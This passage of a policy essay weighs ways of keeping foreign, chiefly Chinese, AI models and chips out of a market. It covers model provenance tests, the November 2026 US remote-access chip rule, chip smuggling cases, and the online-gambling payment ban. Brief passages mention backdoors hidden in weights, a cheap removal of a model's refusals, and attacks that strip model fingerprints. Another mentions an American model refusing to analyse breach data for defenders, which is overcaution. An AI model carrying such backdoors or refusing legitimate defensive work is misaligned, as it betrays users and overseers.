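A supplier's declaration is the easiest evidence to get. The House committees' chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and where they came from. It would give an honest company like DoorDash a standard way to disclose this information. An inspector who doubts the list needs a technical test to check it.

**Comparing outputs.** An inspector can test the product by asking it questions, as the researchers who exposed the fake resellers did. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identified which of 42 model versions was behind an application with more than 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. It worked even when the application gave the model hidden instructions. But the tool chooses from a list of known versions, and a company that trains a model further creates a version that is not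 on the list.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether one model was derived from another. It checks whether a model's answers resemble those of the suspected parent more than those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test identified 80–90% of the derived ones, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. The largest model tested had four billion parameters, so the results may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

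A larger share of the flags would also be wrong in a market where few products broke the rule. An inspector might test 1,000 products, 50 of which contain a banned model, with a test that catches 85% of the violators and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The test would correctly flag about 43 products and wrongly flag 19, so nearly a third of the flags would be false. The inspector could still use the results to decide whose records to demand.

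Distillation makes outputs even less reliable as evidence of origin, because a model trained on another model's answers may sound like that model. An American model may sound like Qwen, for example, or a Chinese one like Claude.

**Comparing weights.** The evidence is much better if the inspector can get the product's weights. A digital fingerprint of the file identifies an exact copy, but changing a single number in the file is enough to prevent a match. More sophisticated tests look for similarities that survive further training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin, including models that had been trained further. A second test, designed to work even when someone tries to hide the connection, still worked after the researchers retrained individual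 layers of a model from scratch.

That is a strong result on a small sample. An accused company can still dispute the findings of a new test. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro with those of Alibaba's Qwen and alleged that Huawei had copied Qwen. Huawei denied this, and outsiders disagreed about whether the group's method could prove copying. A regulator would need to settle on a method before accusing anyone.

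The state would also need a legal power to demand the weights, which many companies consider their most valuable secret. A company could still pass the test by training a new model from scratch on the Chinese model's answers, because the new weights would not be derived from the Chinese ones. That costs far more than downloading the model, so it would appeal more to developers than to a food delivery company.

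**Embedded marks.** A developer can train a model to give a secret response to a secret phrase, then look for that response in other companies' products. Such marks often survive ordinary further training but hold up poorly against deliberate attempts to remove or suppress them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that completely defeated ten recent marking schemes while leaving the models useful.

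A developer whose models a country has banned also has no reason to mark them. It would work better if developers in certified countries marked their models to prove the models were allowed. The importing state could then treat an unmarked model as a reason to ask questions.

### When a derived model stops being foreign

The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a version hosted in Europe. The simplest rule would ban anything derived from a banned model. Inspectors could apply that to Airbnb's customised Qwen with little dispute. But developers often merge several models or train one partly on another's answers, so after a few generations a strict rule could cover a large share of the world's open models.

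A regulator could instead classify a modified model by how much work the second developer did. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if, as a rough guide, the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Cursor has said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Moonshot base. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much compute as the original, so Composer 2 would easily count as an American model by that measure.

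Compute is a poor guide to safety, though. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report estimates that cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost $4,400. Gomes makes the same objection to the EU threshold, which misses the changes that take little compute but matter most. Even a large amount of extra training may not remove a fault in the base model, such as a hidden backdoor.

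It makes more sense to base certification on whether a competent regulator has examined the finished model. An American company could take Chinese weights, alter them, and submit the result to the same tests as a model it had trained itself. If the model passed, the importing state would have the safety assurance it wanted. But China's developers could then reach the market through American partners even if China's regulation didn't improve.

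### Is it worth trying?

The case for restrictions does not depend on a ban reaching everyone. Large companies have lawyers, auditors and investors, and many would drop a Chinese model at the first credible threat. A source told Axios that the government was relying on procurement rules, the threat of the Entity List and public pressure, and called this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that companies will otherwise put price ahead of security. Senator Cotton's office says that developers may have hidden backdoors in the weights and that audits offer only limited assurance against them.

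Opponents first argue that a ban would be costly. In a survey cited in the Y Combinator letter, nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, although not all of those models were Chinese. The letter calls a ban a "tax on intelligence" that foreign competitors would not pay. American substitutes exist but are weaker. In the ranking that the House committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

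DoorDash's evidence suggests that the cost of a ban would vary a great deal. The company told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately but might need six months for one that was part of a larger system. A ban with a year's notice would therefore cost it much less than an immediate one. Notice might not help a start-up much if its whole product depends on a cheap model.

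Opponents also warn that a ban would lead people to hide their use of the models. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is evidence that people break such rules, but not that a ban would increase hidden use. Still, the House committees could question Airbnb because it had no reason to hide what it used, and a ban would give smaller companies a reason to hide what they use.

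Attackers would ignore a ban. An American ban on using DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker who used one of its models in recent breaches at South Korean banks, which the House Homeland Security Committee presents as a warning to the United States. A ban might also hinder some defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems, the American model it tried first refused to analyse the data, so it turned to GLM 5.2.

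Many of the most vocal participants in the debate have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that compete with cheap Chinese ones, although Anthropic opposes a blanket ban and OpenAI later joined the start-ups' letter. Nvidia sells chips to those who run models, and Y Combinator invests in companies that want low prices.

Just Security rejects both a ban and inaction, as does Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). Just Security proposes to let any model into the market if it passes tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Like the EU's AI Act, the tests would apply equally to developers from every country. As with every rule in this field, the main weakness is that people could still download a model that had failed.

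Exclusion would also put little financial pressure on China. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so losing them as users would not reduce those developers' revenue. Sharma, in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), argues that the money comes later, when companies that rely on the free weights buy cloud services and other related products. If so, a ban could cost China future sales, but it would be a much weaker penalty than the one Mexico faced when its airlines could not add flights to the United States.

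### If China keeps its models at home

The best time to control an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it. Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the developer loses control after publication. The importing state has no power before publication, but the developer's own government does.

China has encouraged open releases, and its State Council wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But on 16 October 2026 China proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The restrictions would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use one through a website, app or API. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final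 list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect the copies of Qwen and Kimi K3 that Americans have downloaded. Other open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. Beijing could apparently still refuse a licence for a new model's weights, although the commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs that China will regulate open-weight models in tiers.

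If China stopped its developers from publishing their best weights, American companies could still use those models through an API, but the United States could block the connection and name the foreign provider in a ban. Older weights would remain on American servers but fall behind as newer models came out. Such a decision, which only Beijing could make, would do more to make exclusion easier than anything Washington has considered.

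## Chips and compute: the US rules of November 2026

A state that cannot keep a foreign model out may still be able to stop its developer from training the next one. Developers train and run large models on thousands of specialised chips, and the United States controls the supply of nearly all the best ones. Withholding these chips is the export half of Trager and colleagues' proposal. This does not require tracing a model's origin, but the exporting state has to know where the chips go. Since November 2026, the United States has also tried to control who uses the chips after export.

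### Renting chips that a company may not buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for four years the restrictions covered only the shipping of chips, not their use. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the connected-car rule, had advised in January 2009 that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that could not legally be shipped to China and rent them remotely to a company in Hangzhou.

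Chinese companies used this remote access heavily. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel describes ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips outright through foreign subsidiaries. This has required a licence since November 2023 if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a later rule on chip exports, and it became less clear which older requirements still applied. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese companies may have used the confusion to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences in countries such as Malaysia. A year after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed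 that the 2023 requirement was still in force.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. It took its present name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. Its former chief executive reportedly helped to arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

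American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) reports that they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, they inspected Megaspeed together with Singaporean officials, and Nvidia then stopped selling to it. On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. No authority has found that Megaspeed broke the export rules, and Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of smuggling.

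The department also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. A source told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and had taken some of their assets as security (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US*, 2026). Megaspeed's main Malaysian subsidiary, which had about $2.2 billion in assets at the end of 2024, reportedly pledged its entire business. The source said such prepayments are common in the industry. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

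If these reports are right, a Chinese company paid for many chips in advance, used them and had a claim on the business that owned them. This was probably legal as long as the chips stayed in Malaysia. Thairath Online notes that US rules still allowed companies to rent chips to Chinese customers for use outside China. An inspector who counted the servers might have found them all in place without learning anything about who was using them.

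Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, but into false declarations in the purchase of servers, because it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that the police found insufficient evidence against the former chief executive and complained of limited help from the United States. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

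Under a certification agreement, Singapore would have its own law against supplying uncertified countries, so its police could investigate the diversion itself. They would still need the seller's records, which in this case were mostly in the United States.

### What the new rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule in mid-November 2026 but did not write it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. An export-control expert quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen that happen.

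The rule contains two main licence requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One applies worldwide and depends on who will use the chips. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

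The other requirement depends on the destination. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, because the Commerce Secretary judged that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

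The whole rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it. The 90-day period that several accounts mention is an exception for data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the restricted customers. Section 744.24 gives those data centres until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue. Companies with pending chip sales have only a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way, although Johnson says they get the 90 days. Under section 744.24, the restriction depends on where the customers have their headquarters, whereas Johnson describes the restricted data centres as being in the embargoed countries.

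A data centre that continues to operate without a licence will "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot easily seize servers in Malaysia, but it can block all further shipments to the operator. This threat is serious for a growing company whose customers want the newest chips, but weaker for an operator that plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. Trager and colleagues suggested a similar threshold, licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 chips.

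At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would take a little under six weeks to perform 10^24 operations, which Trager and colleagues give as an example threshold for licensing a model. They would take more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The limit therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing power for many commercial uses, but not enough to train a leading model quickly.

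### A data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 2,000 B200s for its data centre in Johor and rent 500 of them to the Singapore office of a Chinese developer. The seller needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. It also needs one because the developer's parent is in China and 500 B200s come to about 18 million units.

If the data centre were in Japan, the seller would not need a licence for the destination but would still need one for the customer. The same would be true of an American company's data centre in Johor.

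The Malaysian company might tell the seller that all its customers are local, then bring in the Chinese developer a year later. The rule covers this change of use, even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. It also covers American chips inside a foreign-made server, however little of the server's value they account for. But the seller is responsible only for what it knew at the time, with knowledge defined as broadly as in the connected-car rule. BIS would have to discover the new customer itself or hear about it from someone in Johor.

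The developer could also rent 300 B200s from each of three unrelated data centres. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, those networked to work as a unified whole, but three independent ones might each stay below the limit. Splitting the chips this way would be awkward for a single training run, in which they must exchange data constantly, but would work well for answering customers' questions, because each request can go to a different data centre.

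A company could also avoid the rule by changing its nationality. Many Chinese companies have opened offices in Singapore, partly to reduce their exposure to tensions with the United States, which some people call "Singapore-washing", according to AsiaOne. Opening an office is not enough to avoid the rule, but if the founders moved the headquarters and the ultimate parent company to Singapore, the customer might no longer count as Chinese, even with the same engineers and investors. However, BIS expects data centres to check for direct and indirect ownership or control.

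### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to work from news reports, traders' claims and other scattered evidence.

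Later reports also point to large-scale smuggling. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published in October 2025, cites experts who estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. These figures cover different periods and are too rough to show whether smuggling was growing.

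Prosecutions provide firmer evidence about methods, but only about people who got caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Investigators had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. According to prosecutors, people in the wider network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

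Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that had gone to Malaysia, according to Singapore Law Watch (2025). The servers came from the American companies Dell and Super Micro, and officials did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. The investigation began with an anonymous tip, and as with the connected-car rule, the authorities depended on someone inside the trade to tell them the paperwork was false.

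In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors alleged that the group had set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Super Micro was not a defendant.

Most of these cases are small compared with the legal market, where one data centre may hold 100,000 chips. But a developer needs only enough chips in one place for its next model. Tom's Hardware argues that even a small share of China's total computing power can make a big difference if it goes to the most advanced developers.

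### What enforcement depends on

Chips are much harder to make than to smuggle. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Because many stages of production use American technology, the US claims legal authority over advanced chips made anywhere in the world. It can therefore cut off almost all new supply with an order to a handful of companies.

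The manufacturer still has to know its customer. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei processor. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip, and the November rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption if the United States has not approved the chip's designer.

Enforcement is much weaker after the sale. BIS has to process licence applications for five more countries and visit buyers to check that the chips are still there. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. One officer could visit only a small sample of data centres, and would have to tell dummy servers from real ones.

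Sellers do some of this checking. Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune (2025). Sellers know their customers and can refuse to supply them again, but they lose money when they find a problem.

Foreign governments can also help. Fortune (2025) reports that in March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister announced a task force to tighten regulation of data centres, and said Washington wanted to ensure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship". In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. The US nevertheless included Malaysia among the five countries on its new list in November 2026.

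**Checking location from a distance.** A chip could help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns the signed number. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could confirm this way that a chip was in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not answer in less than 17 milliseconds.

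A slow response proves little, because networks are often congested and signals rarely take the shortest path. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in another device near the server. If an owner disconnects the chip, the inspector learns only that it has stopped responding. That is still useful, because BIS could send its one officer to the data centre where 2,000 chips had done so.

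In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Such checks may lead buyers to suspect that the chips can do more than report their location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any.

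None of this helps prevent remote access, because an engineer in Hangzhou can use a chip that correctly reports its location as Johor. The data centre has to identify the customer. This is easier than identifying everyone who uses a chatbot, because renting 760 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $13 million a year, and few companies spend that much without a contract and a credit check. A Chinese developer could still rent through a shell company, or from a reseller that divides a large contract among many customers, but it would be trusting an intermediary with its data and a lot of money.

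### Could a country earn its chips?

The November rule does not depend on the quality of any country's AI regulator. It restricts Chinese companies equally, however good their safety practices or their regulator. For the five additional countries, the test is the risk of diversion, which a government can reduce by policing its ports and data centres, and this has little to do with whether it makes developers test their models.

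The Bureau of Industry and Security's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*) came somewhat closer to certification. It covered chips and the unpublished weights of advanced models, and it divided the world into three tiers. The first tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, which could buy advanced chips under a licence exception (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). Countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, were in the third tier and could not buy any.

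All other countries were in the second tier. Large purchases there counted towards a national limit of about 50,000 H100s over three years, though companies could also qualify for separate allowances. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how a government could roughly double its limit by reaching an understanding with the United States. This gave countries a concrete reason to change their policies, but the understanding was to cover export controls and technology security, not the safety of AI models.

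The rule never fully took effect. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), the American industry's trade group, warned that the rule could "cede global markets to alternative technologies and ecosystems". SIA's members would have lost sales, but Brookings also argued that the rule would significantly undermine American leadership in AI. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026.

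In his 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national regulators. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

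| | Diffusion rule | November 2026 rule | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The US government | The US government | An international agency |
| What matters most | Relations with the United States and protection against diversion | The customer's headquarters, and the risk of diversion in five countries | Whether the country regulates frontier AI adequately |
| How a country could improve its position | Reach an understanding with the United States | Persuade the United States that chips will stay where they should | Improve its AI regulator |

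The United States could probably adopt Belfield's test by itself. BIS issued the November rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows controls for foreign-policy reasons as well as national security. BIS could add a certified regulator to the conditions for a licence. Because so few companies make the chips, only a few other governments would have to agree for the condition to apply almost everywhere.

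This could give a country such as Malaysia or Brazil a strong reason to build a good regulator. Both want data centres, have no comparable source of chips at home, and are not military rivals of the United States. Their governments could weigh the cost of a few hundred inspectors against billions of dollars of investment.

China is a harder case. The United States restricts chip exports to China mainly because it fears China will use the chips for military and intelligence purposes, and a better Chinese AI regulator would not remove that fear. If China expected the United States to refuse the chips anyway, it would have no reason to seek certification to get them.

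American policy also changes too often for chips to be a reliable reward. The government dropped the diffusion rule, loosened its controls on China in January 2026, and then restricted remote access. The January change, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allowed case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, but kept a presumption against sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Mexico needed more than two years to regain its aviation rating. A government that began a similar effort in early 2025 to get chips would have seen the conditions change three times before it finished.

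An international agreement might be more stable, but it would also bind the United States. Most of the advanced chips in American data centres come from Taiwan. Taken literally, Belfield's rule would stop the United States from importing them until it had its own certified regulator.

### How long a cut-off takes to work

A country that loses access to new chips can keep using the ones it has for years, whereas an airline banned from Europe loses its flights there at once.

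Suppose a country has a million H100s when exports stop, and training a leading model takes 100,000 of them for three months. Suppose also that the computing power needed for a leading model triples every year, and a tenth of the country's chips fail or wear out each year.

| Years after the cut-off | Chips needed to match the leading model | Chips the country still has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
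| 1 | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| 2 | 900,000 | 810,000 |
| 3 | 2,700,000 | 729,000 |

The country could keep up for almost two years, although by the end it would have to use every chip for training. If it needed half of them to serve customers, it would fall behind after about 16 months. Smuggling in 140,000 H100s a year, the median estimate for China in 2024, would give a country that used all its chips for training about three more months.

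A country that started with only 100,000 chips would begin to fall behind immediately. Chip controls therefore work faster against countries that are just beginning to build an AI industry than against those that already have leading developers. Remote access changes this, because a country with few chips of its own can rent them, and the owner can end the contract much sooner than chips wear out.

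The delay could help certification, since a government would have time to improve its regulator before its companies suffered much. But companies that saw the cut-off coming could stockpile chips. BIS published the November rule three days after releasing it, which left little time for that. An international body that gave a country a year's notice of decertification would give it both time and reason to buy as many chips as it could.

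### The case for home-made chips

Critics of export controls, including Tom's Hardware, argue that the controls speed up the development of foreign substitutes. This is plausible because Alibaba and ByteDance preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them, and when they no longer could, Huawei gained wealthy customers with a strong interest in helping it improve.

But China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that China adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip that was still legal to sell to them. If China would subsidise its own chips and discourage foreign ones anyway, American sales might slow its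 move to domestic chips but would probably not prevent it.

The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make chips. A BIS official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Output may have grown considerably since then. But if the country in the example above also made 300,000 H100-class chips a year, it would keep up for only about six months longer. To keep up permanently, its production would have to grow about as fast as the leading developers' needs.

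Most countries could not do this, but they could buy from one that had. A certification scheme that excluded China would give Chinese chipmakers a market in every other country that failed certification. A government that could get no other chips would want even inferior ones, and the scheme would lose its leverage over that government. SIA's warning about rival technologies therefore applies at least as strongly to an international agreement as to the diffusion rule, unless the agreement included every country able to make good AI chips.

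### Doing more with fewer chips

The other main objection is that better algorithms reduce the computing power developers need. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia chips that the United States had originally allowed it to buy, far fewer than many people had thought a model of that quality required. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 100,000 chips at the time of the cut-off would take about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. A country with a fixed number of chips could then train models that used to be out of its reach, even as it fell further behind the leading developers.

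Supporters of controls reply that better algorithms help everyone, and help those with many chips the most. Developers also need chips to test new algorithms and to run finished models for customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the restrictions on advanced chips, not money.

This is a good answer if the aim is to put pressure on a government, because a country whose companies keep falling behind has a reason to seek certification. It is much less reassuring if the aim is to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a competitor has a better one.

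Regulators could lower their thresholds as algorithms improve. If efficiency tripled every year, keeping the November rule equally strict would require cutting its limit from about 760 H100s to about 250 after one year and about 85 after two. Renting 85 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $1.5 million a year. Many ordinary businesses could afford that, so data centres would have to investigate far more customers.

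## Online gambling: blocking payments, and what trade law allows

A foreign developer that has enough chips and can reach its users still has to collect their money, and a government can try to block those payments. When the United States tried to shut out online casinos and poker rooms, many of them licensed in Antigua and Barbuda, Congress passed a law in 2006 requiring banks and card networks to refuse the payments. Antigua had already challenged the underlying gambling laws at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so the episode also shows how trade law might treat a certification ban.

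### How banks came to police gambling

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act makes it a crime for a gambling business to accept payments for unlawful online bets, punishable by up to five years in prison. Most of the businesses were abroad, so the Act also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules for the companies that moved the money. *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act and Its Implementing Regulations* (Yeh and Doyle, 2010) describes these rules, which became binding in June 2010.

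Card payments are the easiest to block. A merchant's bank gives the merchant a code for its type of business, and the customer's bank can decline any payment with the gambling code. Card companies and money transmitters such as PayPal got no exemptions.

Other payments carry less information. The coded line on a cheque identifies the payer's bank and account but not the recipient. The regulators therefore put most of the duty on the gambling business's own bank. They exempted American banks that send customers' transfers abroad, because those banks had "no reasonably practical steps" to stop them. A player could still wire money to a casino's foreign account without the American bank breaking the rules.

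The regulators considered publishing a list of illegal operators, as the Treasury does for terrorists and drug traffickers, but decided against it. They would have had to interpret many state and federal gambling laws, operators could take payments under other names, and the list would quickly go out of date. A certification scheme would avoid the first problem, because an international body would decide which countries had failed, but it would still have the other two.

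Some payment companies also refused to process payments for lawful gambling, because the profit did not justify the risk. The regulators said they had no power to make the companies accept these payments. Under an AI payment ban, banks might likewise turn away small developers from certified countries to avoid the work of checking.

### Who left and who stayed

Congress passed the bill early on a Saturday. PartyGaming, the London-listed owner of PartyPoker, announced before Monday that it would stop taking American players, and the other listed companies followed. Online gambling companies lost $8 billion in stock market value in a day, according to the legal website Gambling and the Law. PartyGaming later paid $105 million to settle with American prosecutors over its business before the Act.

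The payment rules cannot explain this exit, because banks did not have to follow them until more than three years later. Rose (2006), a law professor, thought the Act should have added little to an operator's legal worries. Listed companies probably left because their investors and directors could no longer tolerate the risk of prosecution.

Payment companies were also vulnerable to prosecution. Neteller had reportedly processed more than $10 billion between American customers and offshore gambling sites since 1999. It first waited for the regulations, according to E-Commerce Times, but left the American market after prosecutors charged its founders in January 2007. It then agreed to pay $136 million and return another $96 million to customers.

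Two private companies, PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, stayed and took over much of the market. PokerStars argued that poker was a game of skill and so was not covered by the Act. Analysts told InformationWeek that reliable figures had become much harder to get because private companies did not have to publish their results, so it is unclear how far American online gambling fell overall. In 2010 Representative Jim McDermott, who wanted to legalise and tax it, said that millions of Americans still gambled online every day.

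Players used electronic cheques, transfers and disguised card payments to get around the block. In April 2011 prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker, along with several payment processors. They alleged that the processors had set up sham online shops for goods such as golf balls and jewellery, so that banks would mistake poker deposits for ordinary purchases. When banks detected this, the poker companies allegedly offered to invest in small, struggling banks that would handle the payments. The government also seized the companies' web addresses. PokerStars settled for $731 million in 2012 without admitting wrongdoing. Other offshore sites kept taking American bets, and many later accepted cryptocurrency.

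The most determined companies kept operating despite the payment rules, but the rules made it harder to do so without deceiving a bank. That helped prosecutors, because bank fraud carries up to 30 years in prison, compared with five under the 2006 Act.

### What a payment ban would do to AI

A similar rule could stop many people from paying for a foreign chatbot subscription or API account. Card payments include the merchant's country and business code. AI companies generally share broad codes with other sellers of software or digital goods, so card networks would need to create a separate code for AI. They could then decline payments to AI companies in uncertified countries.

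A payment might not go to the country where the developer trained the model. A Chinese developer could collect subscriptions through a company in Singapore. A customer who subscribes through an iPhone app usually pays Apple, and one who uses a reseller pays the reseller. The importing state would have to make these companies check their suppliers, or extend the ban to the payments these companies send abroad. Large business payments would be easier to police than a gambler's wire transfer, because the payer normally has a contract and an invoice.

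A payment ban would not stop people from using free chatbots or downloaded weights. A casino needs to take stakes and pay out winnings, but an AI developer can offer a free service for years if its investors or government will cover the losses. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used. Blocking payments would therefore work better as a way to cost an uncertified country money than as a way to keep its AI out.

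### Antigua's case

Antigua complained to the WTO in March 2003 about three older American laws that banned remote gambling across state or national borders. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), each country lists the services it will open to foreigners. The United States had listed "other recreational services (except sporting)". It denied that this included gambling, but the WTO's judges ruled that it did. They treated the ban as limiting the number of foreign suppliers to zero, which broke the American promise.

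*The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009) presents the case as an example of such promises having unexpected consequences. AI could lead to more of these, because many countries promised to open data processing and other computer services long before ChatGPT existed, and a panel might decide that a chatbot belongs in one of those categories.

The United States then relied on an exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". It said that remote gambling encouraged money laundering, fraud, addiction and gambling by children. To decide whether a ban is necessary, WTO judges consider four things, which the WTO's 2005 appeal report applied to gambling:

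1. **The importance of the aim.** The judges accepted that these American interests were "vital and important in the highest degree".
2. **The measure's contribution to it.** A complete ban on remote gambling was bound to help to some extent.
3. **The harm to trade.** The ban restricted trade significantly, but the judges gave this little weight because remote gambling was fast, anonymous and easy to set up.
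4. **The alternatives.** A ban is unnecessary if a less restrictive measure is reasonably available and would give the importing country the level of protection it wants. The alternative cannot be merely theoretical or impose prohibitive costs.

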